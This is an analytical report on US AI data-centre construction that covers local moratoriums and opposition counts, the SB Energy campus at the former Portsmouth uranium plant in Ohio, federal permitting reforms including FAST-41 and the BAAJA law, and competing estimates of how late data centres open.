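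SemiAnalysis has the opposite incentive. It sells construction data to technology companies, industrial firms and Wall Street investors, and it has publicly defended its forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW in 2027. A finding that moratoriums were stopping many projects would undermine that forecast. In Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), *Datacenters 2027*, it dismisses an investor's doubts about the forecast as a "hunch". But its clients would lose money if it missed real delays, and it has raised its estimate and warned about Texas.

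Both companies keep their project lists behind a paywall, so outsiders can't easily check either count.

### How both counts can be right

A rough conversion from dollars to gigawatts narrows the gap a little. The Abilene campus cost about $26 billion per gigawatt including chips. Project Blue's first phase comes to about $12.6 billion per gigawatt, probably because the figure leaves out the customer's computers. At those prices, the $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 represents about 8 to 16 GW, still three to seven times SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW.

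Some of the difference comes from what each company includes. SemiAnalysis's audit covers only places with moratoriums, whereas Data Center Watch counts any local opposition, including lawsuits and refused rezonings. A campus like Project Jupiter, whose opponents used a permit hearing and the courts, would be in the SemiAnalysis audit only if it were also in a place with a moratorium. The 2.3 GW therefore leaves out projects that opposition has delayed elsewhere.

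The stage of the projects probably matters most. Data Center Watch's totals use announced investment, but Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that nearly all the well-known withdrawals and refusals involve projects that existed only on paper, with no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Stopping such a project can remove billions of dollars from the announced total without reducing the computing power that comes online in the next two years.

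Data Center Watch's headline totals also combine blocked and delayed projects. In February, Sightline Climate was tracking only nine cancelled projects, Axios reported, and most of the affected projects faced delays. But Sightline expected the spread of moratoriums to raise the risk of cancellation.

A blocked project can also move to another site. Suppose a company needs one 500 MW campus, and developers propose sites for it in three counties at $10 billion each. Two counties refuse and the third approves. Counting blocked projects would give a loss of $20 billion, but the company gets all the computing power it wanted. If the third site opens six months later than the first would have, the company loses only six months' use of 500 MW.

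SemiAnalysis's figure is the better guide for forecasting 2027, although it understates total opposition. Data Center Watch's count is more useful for judging how hard it is to get a new site approved, which will affect capacity in later years.

### How developers respond

Keeping spare sites is the easiest protection against a local ban. Land is a small part of the cost of a data centre (0.6 percent of the planned first-phase investment at Project Blue), so a large company can afford to hold more than it needs. A spare site is much more useful if it also has a place in the queue for power, which costs more. In Texas, holding a place for a gigawatt requires $50 million in security. Spare sites are presumably part of the "structural oversupply" of early-stage projects that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe.

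A developer who expects to lose often withdraws before the vote. Many zoning codes bar a refused applicant from resubmitting much the same plan for up to a year, but a developer who withdraws in time can often reapply sooner. Withdrawing also avoids a public defeat that might encourage opponents elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states. Some of these may return in a different form, so it is too early to count them all as lost.

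Some developers refile with a design that meets the main objection. Beale switched to air cooling near Tucson, and Project Jupiter's developers replaced turbines with fuel cells. During a moratorium, a developer can prepare its power study and equipment orders while it waits for the new rules. If the wait for electricity is four years anyway, a one-year pause on zoning may not delay the project. Other developers have begun to contest refusals and are already winning, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

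Developers are also offering communities more money. Barkin and colleagues report that some now offer credits towards household electricity bills. One of their examples is AirTrunk, which has proposed a A$3.7 billion data centre in New South Wales and offered the community A$37 million, or 1 percent of the cost.

An American developer could easily afford the same share. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, 1 percent of the cost of a 100 MW site is $26 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delay costs a site of that size about $2 million a day, so the payment would be worth making if it brought the opening forward by two weeks. But many residents don't mainly want money, and a payment does little for those who object to noise or to losing farmland.

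Companies are also changing how they negotiate. Amazon's cloud business and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept local officials from naming them. They give up very little by doing this, and secrecy was one of the main complaints about Project Blue.

These methods work best against local restrictions. A company with spare sites in three Texas counties is protected if one county passes a ban, but not if the state stops issuing permits in all three. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) reports that investors often treat opposition as a problem better community education can fix. Education may work in some towns, but the state pauses suggest that it isn't enough.

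### Why opposition may matter more from 2028

The moratoriums passed in 2026, however strict, came too late to have much effect on data centre openings in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give average build times of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. At those averages, without a moratorium, a developer who won a zoning vote and started building in October 2026 would have opened in November 2027 with on-site power or November 2028 with grid power.

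Barkin and colleagues say in SemiAnalysis that about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest states is already under construction. They expect the US to add 62.2 GW in 2028, but most of that hasn't been started. Their low estimate of delays is therefore weak evidence that opposition will remain harmless.

#### Pauses that turn into permanent rules

The rules that officials write during a moratorium usually remain in force after it expires, according to a SemiAnalysis thread summarised in PulseAugur's *US sees over 50 temporary data center moratoriums amid regulatory shift*. The article adds that local governments often lack the power to make a moratorium permanent. A nine-month pause delays a site's capacity by at most about nine months, while a rule requiring data centres to be far from any house could make the site permanently unusable.

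Aton notes that a patchwork of local rules adds time and expense to projects, and that companies would have to lobby hundreds of governments to change them. But clear standards tell a developer in advance what it must do, so some places could become easier to build in once their moratoriums end. The outcome depends on whether officials write the rules to manage data centres or to keep them out. Many officials are writing rules before any developer has applied, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), so there is no particular project to bargain over.

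#### Fewer willing places

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about electricity costs and local control. People are more likely to organise a ballot measure where opposition is already strong, so these places are not a random sample. The results still give council members elsewhere good reason to be nervous about approving a project.

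The property firm CBRE now lists local approvals alongside power and fibre among the factors that decide where data centres go (Vincent, 2026). If fewer places accept data centres, developers will concentrate in those that do and compete for the same grid capacity and electricians. A ban in one county could then slow a project in another.

Developers are still proposing large data centres. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 proposals worldwide for sites above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, which it calls a historic level. But developers who expect more refusals have a reason to propose more sites, so the high count is only weak evidence that opposition isn't working.

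#### The new governors

Among the states holding state elections in November, Barkin and colleagues studied the 13 with the largest planned data centre additions for 2028. In the ten that were electing a governor, nine of the 20 main candidates wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted conditions, such as water studies or payment for grid upgrades. The split was about even between the parties.

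Conditions on new data centres mostly add cost, so a developer that can pay can keep building. A pause stops any developer that still needs a permit. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain about 30 GW of capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won in every state, the states whose winners wanted a pause would contain 5.7 GW, mainly because both candidates in Ohio and Oregon wanted one.

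Texas has close to 30 percent of the national additions planned for 2028, or about 18 GW. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium, won the Texas governorship. Adding Texas to the 5.7 GW gives at least 24 GW in states whose next governor campaigned for a pause, nearly 40 percent of the national total. Much of this capacity could still open on time, because some projects already have their permits and others won't need them for a while.

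The length of the freeze in Texas will probably matter more than all the local moratoriums combined. The legislature's regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. The freeze on air permits will last about eight months if it continues until the session ends, and nearly a year if the state waits for new rules to take effect in late summer. Barkin and colleagues estimate the extra delay at five to nine months compared with a restart in December.

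If the 18 GW were spread evenly over 2028, each month of delay would push 1.5 GW into 2029. Delaying every project by five to nine months would move about 8 to 14 GW. The real figure should be well below this, since some sites don't need a new state permit and some have slack in their schedules. But even a quarter of it would roughly match or exceed the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis attributes to local moratoriums. Abbott could still lift the freeze in the few weeks before he leaves office in January, but each developer would then have to get its permit before Hinojosa could stop permits again.

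## The Portsmouth campus in Ohio: federal land and faster federal review

The federal government can offer developers its own land and promise them quick reviews. It is trying both in Pike County, Ohio, at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium for weapons and reactors for decades. The Department of Energy owns the site, one of 16 it listed in 2025 as possible locations for data centres, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, plans to build 10 GW there, more than eight times the size of the Abilene campus.

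| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | the administration announces the campus as part of a trade deal with Japan |
| 20 March 2026 | officials break ground on the federal site |
| 28 May 2026 | SB Energy applies for a state permit to build on private land nearby |
| 17 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a 20-year lease of about 8 GW |
| 18 November 2026 | county commissioners approve outline terms |
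| 29 January 2027 | federal permitting due to finish |
| 2028 | first 800 MW due |
| 2032 | construction due to finish |

Money is probably not the constraint. SB Energy has a tenant for most of the campus, and the chip maker Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in the company and provide credit support (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

The first 800 MW will run mainly on the existing grid. The uranium plant once drew around 2 GW, so the area already has large transmission lines, which may be why the first phase can avoid a long wait. That advantage comes from the site's industrial past, so a disused private steelworks might offer it too.

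The later phases are much larger. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than 9 GW of gas generation and over $4 billion on transmission lines. To finish by 2032, it would have to add about 2.3 GW a year from 2029, the equivalent of nearly two Abilene campuses. Unless SB Energy has already reserved gas turbines, waiting for them could delay these phases longer than any permit.

OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs through 2032, in a county of about 27,000 people. At Abilene's rate of 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt, the data centres would need an average of about 10,000 workers for six years. OpenAI's figure may include the power plants or count everyone hired over the whole period.

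### Federal land or farmland?

Much of the campus may not be on federal land. SB Energy's May application described a 10 GW complex on 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland to the north and east of the old plant. The company later said it would build on both the private and federal land, for a combined 10 GW, but hadn't decided how to divide the capacity between them, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). In its request for fast-track federal treatment, SB Energy described the complex as next to the federal site.

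Contamination may be one reason. The clean-up of the uranium plant will continue into the next decade, and Forster could not establish how much of the land is ready for building.

The two kinds of land come with different requirements:

| Requirement | Federal site | Private land nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning | usually doesn't apply | applies wherever the local government has zoning |
| Property tax | exempt | owed, unless local officials grant an exemption |
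| NEPA review | needed before the department leases the land | needed only if the project requires a federal permit, money or approval |
| Historic preservation review | needed | needed only with federal involvement |
| Check for contamination | needed | depends on the land's history |
| State air permit | needed for generators and gas plants | the same |

Building on federal land therefore replaces a local vote with a federal study. That could help developers where residents are hostile, and more of them are. Heatmap News polling, reported in *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. But a developer with friendly neighbours and clean farmland may be better off not leasing from the federal government.

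Although SB Energy's land is private, building on it still requires a federal review. The project would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to Salley (2026), in *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*. Filling federally protected waters requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, and the Corps must carry out a NEPA review before issuing one.

SB Energy needed a wetlands permit partly because of the layout it preferred. Its application included an alternative, with clusters of smaller buildings, that avoided every stream and wetland and would probably not have required the permit.

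Building on private land also gave the county something to bargain with. Under the outline terms in Pike County (2026), SB Energy would be exempt from property tax on each building for 15 years and would instead pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17. That is about 0.6 percent of what 10 GW would cost at Abilene's price per gigawatt. Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reported that officials finalised the terms at 1:30 a.m. and the commissioners approved them the same day. The terms are not binding and SB Energy still needs a definitive agreement, so federal backing has not removed the need to negotiate locally.

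### Eight months after the groundbreaking

In November SB Energy was starting to grade a limited area where it already had permits and would not disturb any waterways. It expected to begin building the first 800 MW before the end of the year, according to Forster (2026), *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*. In August it had planned to start in October. A forecaster who counted construction time from the March ceremony would have started counting about eight months too early.

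The 2028 date is still plausible. Abilene's first building was running about 16 months after crews began clearing land. At that pace, if work started in December 2026, the first computers at Portsmouth would be running around April 2028. To have all 800 MW running that year, SB Energy would need to work on several buildings at once.

The campus has been in a federal programme called FAST-41 since June 2026. Agencies publish a timetable for each project, and the Permitting Council presses them to keep to it. They need the council's permission to extend a deadline. The federal Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) lists two of four reviews as complete and the other two as expected by 29 January 2027, about seven and a half months after the project joined.

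That date includes an extension, which the council gave the Corps on 28 September because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. The area in the company's state filings has fallen from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. SB Energy says it dropped the parcels for several reasons, including to keep the development in one piece. It says it still plans 10 GW, partly through projects that are not in this application.

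The extension has probably delayed the first phase only slightly, since the company can start on land where it doesn't need the Corps's permit. It may affect later buildings more. In October, *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reported new state filings for six data-centre buildings and a large gas plant on the surrounding land.

Even with the extension, the federal review looks quick. The Corps is preparing an environmental assessment, which federal law has limited to one year since 2023. If the Corps finishes in January, FAST-41 may have saved four or five months compared with that limit, though the Corps might have finished early anyway. Newsday cites a study finding that NEPA reviews often take nearly five years and run to almost 600 pages, but figures like those describe an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of review.

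FAST-41 has little record with data centres. The Permitting Council told Manufacturing Dive that it finished 22 projects in the first year of the current administration, and 17 of them were mines.

### Two executive orders

President Biden signed the first order on data-centre permitting on 14 January 2025. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites for large AI data centres, lease them to developers and complete the reviews in time for construction to start by the beginning of 2026. The data centres were to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027. A developer could have saved the 6 to 12 months that rezoning usually takes, but would have spent some of that time negotiating a federal lease.

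President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with his own, though he kept the idea of using federal land. The new order covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, and the power plants and lines that serve them. It has four main parts:

- Agencies should find more "categorical exclusions", types of project that need no detailed NEPA study.
- Agencies should presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger a review.
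- Large projects can join FAST-41.
- EPA should speed up air permits and the reuse of contaminated land.

A categorical exclusion could save up to a year on a project that would otherwise need an environmental assessment. But 16 months after the order, the Corps is still preparing an assessment for Portsmouth, one of the administration's favourite projects. The first phase will also miss the Energy Department's 2027 target for its 16 sites.

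The instruction to EPA may help more developers. Two months later, the agency issued its guidance on starting work before an air permit arrives. This could save several months on both private and federal land wherever the permit is on the critical path.

### The Supreme Court and the railway

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what a NEPA review has to cover. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil in Utah in December 2021, but an appeals court overturned the approval because the board had not fully studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. The Court held that an agency need not study separate projects that its decision might encourage, and that judges should defer to the agency's choices about how much to study.

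For data centres, the ruling probably lets the Corps concentrate on the streams SB Energy wants to fill and write less about gas plants that other agencies regulate. FERC could similarly spend less time on the data centre at the end of a pipeline. This might save the agencies a few months of writing.

Fewer lawsuits, or lawsuits that failed sooner, would save more time. Almost three and a half years passed between the railway's approval and the Supreme Court's decision. The office of Rep. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports permitting reform, gives a similar figure of nearly four years for the average delay caused by litigation. That average can apply only to projects that are challenged in court, so it is weak evidence about the delay a typical data centre would face.

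### Pipelines and large loads

FERC estimates that it has saved 70 days, which is about 12 percent of the 19 months that the short pipeline for Meta's Louisiana campus will take. Saving that much time would help at a site like Project Jupiter, where the pipeline is probably on the critical path, but Jupiter would still have missed its original August deadline.

FERC could save more time on grid connections. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission system. Large customers who agreed to cut their power use on request would get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days. Farney allows 12 to 18 months for a power study and design, so a 60-day study might save ten months or more.

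The utility would still have to order transformers and build lines, which takes up most of a four-year wait. The faster study therefore helps most where the grid has spare capacity, or where no upgrade is needed because the customer is willing to switch off for a few hours a year. It does little in Texas, the country's fastest-growing market, because FERC has almost no authority over the ERCOT grid.

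In December 2025 FERC also ordered PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, to write clearer rules for data centres built beside power plants. The rules could help Portsmouth's later phases if SB Energy places the gas plants next to the buildings.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress spent about a year on permitting bills. The SPEED Act, which would have reduced the number of federal actions that trigger NEPA, passed the House 221 to 196, CIO Dive reported. A narrower bill, the Protect American AI Act, would have shielded data-centre permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews. A House committee postponed its vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026).

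The bill that succeeded was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes three changes to lawsuits over environmental reviews:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, instead of six years.
- Only people who commented during the public comment period can sue.
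- A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can't cancel the approval.

If the Corps approves Portsmouth's permit on 29 January 2027 and the new limit applies, the deadline to sue will be 28 June, before any building opens. FAST-41 had already shortened the limit to two years, which would have lasted until January 2029, so the new law would remove 19 months of legal uncertainty. The law may benefit lenders first, and it would not necessarily speed up construction by 19 months, because developers can usually keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge stops them.

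BAAJA also limits the scope and length of reviews and gives the federal government more power to approve certain large transmission lines (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. A transmission line that benefits from the new rules is unlikely to carry power before the 2030s. That might be in time for Portsmouth's last phases, but not for a scenario set in 2027 or 2028.

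The possible savings in this table are rough estimates, apart from FERC's 70 days. No finished AI data centre yet demonstrates any of them.

| Federal change | Possible saving | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order | 6–12 months of rezoning, minus time for a lease | revoked after six months |
| July 2025 order | up to 12 months where an agency can skip an assessment | Portsmouth still needs one |
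| *Seven County* ruling | a few months of review, or years if it prevents a lawsuit | the railway case itself |
| FERC's faster work | 70 days | FERC's own figure |
| Large-load rules | 10 months or more of study | too recent for a new grid-connected site to have opened |
| BAAJA | 19 months less legal risk for a FAST-41 project, more for others | signed 3 December 2026 |

### Why most data centres gain little

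Most private data centres don't need a NEPA review, because their developers use private land and their own money and need no federal permit. The most common exceptions are projects that need a federal wetlands permit, but these permits have become easier to avoid. Dozens of data centres have skipped them since a court ruling reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects, according to *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026).

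A faster NEPA review could have helped with Project Jupiter's pipeline in New Mexico, but it would not have helped the Digital Gateway, Project Blue or the Texas sites waiting for state air permits.

The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) has separate titles on NEPA, the Clean Water Act, endangered species, historic preservation and transmission, but none on the state air permits that gas-powered campuses need. Portsmouth's 9.2 GW of gas plants could emit about 35 times the major-source threshold for nitrogen oxides if they ran continuously at 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour. Ohio's regulators will have to review the plants whether or not the turbines are on federal land.

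Federal reform is therefore most useful for interstate pipelines, long transmission lines and federal sites. These matter more as campuses grow, since a 10 GW site can't rely on spare capacity in the local grid. A 200 MW data centre on private land may gain nothing from the reform.

### Objections and replies

Environmental groups, including the League of Conservation Voters, opposed BAAJA, arguing that it weakens safeguards on gas pipelines and other fossil-fuel projects. They also fear the administration will keep obstructing renewable energy anyway. Critics also say it reduces the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews. Camacho (2026), in *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA*, objects to its provisions on data centres and community input. Earthjustice warned that BAAJA would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout".

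Supporters reply that the law will also speed up the transmission lines that wind and solar farms need, and that it protects permits already issued, which renewable developers wanted. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours reform, argues that NEPA reviews are burdensome and vulnerable to litigation. It adds that the law writes public comment into NEPA and makes data centres pay for the costs they impose on the grid. Some supporters even said that the law would not help data centres at all. Heatmap News rejects both that claim and the idea that the law is an unqualified gift to data centres.

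Portsmouth offers some support to both sides. SB Energy moved its project away from a cultural site during the review, and the federal notice credited the change with "significantly reducing impact to sensitive cultural resources". Nobody had to win a lawsuit to get this change, and BAAJA allows such changes because most of its limits on courts apply after an agency has decided. But a developer may be more willing to move when a judge could otherwise cancel its permit. Now that a court will probably order nothing more than a corrected document, tribes and residents will have less to bargain with if the next company refuses to move.

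## How late are data centres? Measured build times and the dispute over 2026

Abilene, Colossus and Project Jupiter are well known because they are so large, so they may be a poor guide to how late data centres usually are. Several organisations track dozens or hundreds of projects, but they disagree about whether construction is getting faster. In 2026 they argued publicly about whether half of the year's new US capacity would open on time.

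### The largest sites

For each large AI campus, Epoch AI dates the start of construction, first operation, and the point at which the whole site can draw 1 GW. Satellite images rarely show whether computers are running, so Epoch usually assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished.

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI often counts the cooling units and fans outside the buildings and calculates how much heat they could remove. About 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On a campus growing as fast as Abilene did between May and November 2026, an overestimate by a factor of 1.4 equals more than three months of construction. Abilene is better documented than most sites, with figures from six sources ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

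A building can also look finished without being in use. Epoch AI had expected Abilene to reach 600 MW on 1 April 2026, but a post by Oracle implied that only about half of that was running three weeks later. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI then moved its forecast for 600 MW to late May and its forecast for the opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, but this range relies heavily on forecasts. At the time, none of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW first had done so. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2, which actually took about 15 months from the purchase of the warehouse.

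The table compares the forecasts from November 2025 with Epoch AI's estimates a year later. Most of the recent power figures come from its directory of sites, and the new completion dates come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1 GW | January 2026 | passed, date unclear; 1,037 MW of IT power |
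| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1 GW | February 2026 | passed by mid-June 2026; now 1,246 MW of IT power |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | 1 GW, borderline | March 2026 | probably not reached; 636 MW of IT power |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 1 GW | May 2026 | probably not reached; 676 MW of IT power |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026; 824 MW of IT power |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | whole site | September 2027 | second quarter of 2028 |
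| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | first phase | January 2028 | whole site in 2028 |

The gigawatt milestones refer to facility power, which is usually 20 to 40 percent higher than IT power. Epoch AI made its forecasts for the first five sites only two to eight months ahead, and at least two sites still missed them by about four months. The Microsoft and Meta sites look later, but changes in the estimates may account for some of the apparent delay. Fayetteville was only ever expected to reach about a gigawatt, and in April 2026 Epoch AI stopped counting several older buildings as part of Prometheus.

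A forecaster could have been wrong about most of the dates and still roughly right about the combined capacity a few months later. By the end of November 2026, the five sites could draw between 5.3 and 6.2 GW in total, more than the 5 GW they would have drawn at one gigawatt each, with Colossus 2 well above one gigawatt.

Those few months matter more to a company that wants the largest site. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the record grows by about half during a four-month delay.

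### Are builds getting faster?

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects, totalling 9 GW, that were due to open in 2025. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, estimates that these made up 82 percent of the capacity the US added that year. It found that the typical build had become about five months shorter, but BloombergNEF found no improvement. Helen Kou, BloombergNEF's head of US power research, told Latitude Media (2026) that she had expected new technology and business models to speed projects up.

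| | SynMax | BloombergNEF |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | due in 2025, with work under way | the US pipeline, including early-stage proposals |
| Clock starts | land clearing | before the developer has committed to the project |
| Clock stops | construction finished or site online | site operational |
| Change | about five months faster | none at any stage |

The different starting points explain part of the disagreement. A developer who spends two years getting a grid connection and then builds in 15 months is fast by SynMax's measure and slow by BloombergNEF's. Developers told Kou that permits and grid connections had become the main obstacles, and SynMax's measure excludes most of that wait.

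But BloombergNEF also found no change in the time from the start of construction to operation, which is close to what SynMax measures. SynMax's baseline may explain some of the remaining gap. SynMax describes the five months as the difference between planners' older assumptions and the times it observed in 2025. If planners had overestimated build times, part of the improvement is just a correction to their assumptions. SynMax also excludes the most extreme delays and a few exceptionally fast projects from its median.

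The fast projects it leaves out include Meta's tents, fabric structures that let the company install AI chips before the permanent buildings were ready. At one site, the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing began. Meta's 11 projects nevertheless took longer than the industry average.

SynMax also concludes that large campuses now go up as quickly as smaller data centres. This is plausible, but large campuses made up 94 percent of its sample, leaving few smaller sites for comparison.

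Builders can finish faster and still miss as many deadlines if they also promise earlier dates. A builder that used to promise 24 months and take 24, but now promises 15 and takes 19, finishes five months sooner than before but four months after its deadline. SynMax's data was also the basis for a Financial Times report, covered by Tom's Hardware, that about 40 percent of sites due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late.

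### How a forecast became a headline

On 24 February 2026, Sightline Climate's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the data centre capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open that year. Half of the pipeline "may not materialize", according to the report's title.

Sightline Climate (2026) counted about 140 data centre projects worldwide due in 2026, totalling at least 16 GW. About 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW had only been announced, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The firm also found that 26 percent of the global capacity expected in 2025 was delayed.

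If those construction figures were complete and the build times held, about 69 percent of the 16 GW would be late. The lower forecast suggests that Sightline expected some developers to build unusually fast or suspected it had missed some construction sites.

Even the pessimistic end of the forecast would have meant a record year. If only half of the 16 GW opened on time, 2026 would still add 8 GW, compared with the nearly 6 GW that Sightline counted for 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the previous record.

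The claim became stronger as others repeated it. On the day of the report, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the sites would be delayed "or may never be built at all". According to Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026), Bloomberg applied Sightline's research on 1 April to the US, where about 12 GW was due and only a third was under construction. Semafor (2026) summarised Bloomberg's finding as nearly half of the projects facing delay or cancellation, and said the whole build-out was slowing.

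Tom's Hardware then ran the headline *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, which presents a forecast as something that has already happened. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* made the same change in its headline but still presented the claim as a forecast in the text. TechSpot (2026) described Sightline's global figures as US figures and gave the announced capacity as 16 GW instead of 11.

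In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the numbers under Sightline's new name, Currence. The count of construction sites was five months old by then.

Delay is very different from cancellation. Sightline's forecast counts a site as a failure if it opens in February 2027 instead of November 2026, but that site loses only three months of computing.

#### Other estimates

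Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion from different data. Using schedules from a firm called Aterio, it found that historically only about 72 percent of data centres due within four quarters had opened on time. In May it expected about 60 percent to open on time in the coming year. It named shortages of labour and equipment as the most common causes of delay.

The bank still expected US openings to grow by about 60 percent, from 8.5 GW in 2025 to 13.7 GW in 2026. It counted 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and expected another 11.5 GW by the end of the year. It also gives 13.6 GW as the amount scheduled for 2026, almost the same as its forecast, so it's unclear how much capacity its adjustment for delays removed.

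The investment bank Jefferies is sometimes cited in the same argument, but it measured unmet demand rather than delays. According to Editorji's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending*, the bank found that 8.9 GW opened in 2025 while customers wanted 21.1 GW. Jefferies blames this shortage of about 12 GW on the supply chain. Such a shortage can exist even if every project opens on time, because developers may not have planned to build enough.

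### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dismissed the claim that half of 2026 capacity was late or cancelled, arguing that such counts rely on unchecked press releases. By their satellite count, just two of the largest cloud companies had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves, which was more than Sightline's figure for the US projects due in 2026.

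This comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the capacity they counted may have been due later. The same problem affects a comparison with *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), which gives BloombergNEF's count of more than 23 GW under construction worldwide. But two companies exceeded Sightline's total for the whole US, which is a good reason to doubt it.

They also argued that much of the missing capacity was never likely to open in 2026. Energy Abundance had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site. APR Energy was still looking for a customer when it proposed a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase in early 2026.

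Another Texas project, Cloudburst, shows how easily a tracker can exaggerate a delay. The developer planned 1.2 GW in total but only 50 MW of it for 2026. Some public estimates count all 1.2 GW, a tenth of the 12 GW in Bloomberg's report, as due in 2026. The first 50 MW does look late, since crews hadn't started the building's shell by June.

SemiAnalysis usually takes a project seriously only once the developer has secured at least two of land, a power source and permits. It expects most other projects in 2028 or later. Over the six months to June, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for sites that the largest companies were building for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that developers build and lease out.

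A stable forecast can still be inaccurate. SemiAnalysis had already excluded the projects it considered doubtful, so its forecast is weak evidence of how often developers miss their own dates. It has also had to revise individual predictions, including one that Project Jupiter would not get power until 2029.

A year-end total also does not show delays within the year. Abilene's last two buildings were due in mid-2026 and opened in about November, so they count in full towards capacity at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimates rental revenue at $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year, so a four-month delay to the two buildings' 206 MW would mean roughly $700–800 million in lost revenue.

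### What had opened by late 2026?

As of early December, nobody seems to have published a US total for the year, so we can't yet say how much of the capacity due in 2026 arrived on time. At the first quarter's pace of 2.2 GW, the year would end at 8.8 GW, barely above Goldman Sachs' figure for 2025. To reach the bank's forecast, openings had to average more than 3.8 GW a quarter for the rest of the year.

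Colossus 2 and Abilene provided a good share of that. Together they added about 1.6 GW of IT power between January and the end of November, or more than 2 GW including cooling and other equipment. If half of the 12 GW in Bloomberg's report opened in 2026, the two sites would account for over a third of that 6 GW.

Only 1.4 percent of data-centre space in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE figures reported by Vincent. This fits both accounts, because customers would fill new buildings quickly whether or not they were finished on time.

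The final total for 2026 may not settle the dispute, because the trackers still disagree about 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide, but only at sites larger than 50 MW. Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the US alone, and SynMax estimated about 11 GW. If 8 GW opened in 2026, that could be a record compared with Sightline's 2025 figure, but a sharp fall compared with SynMax's.

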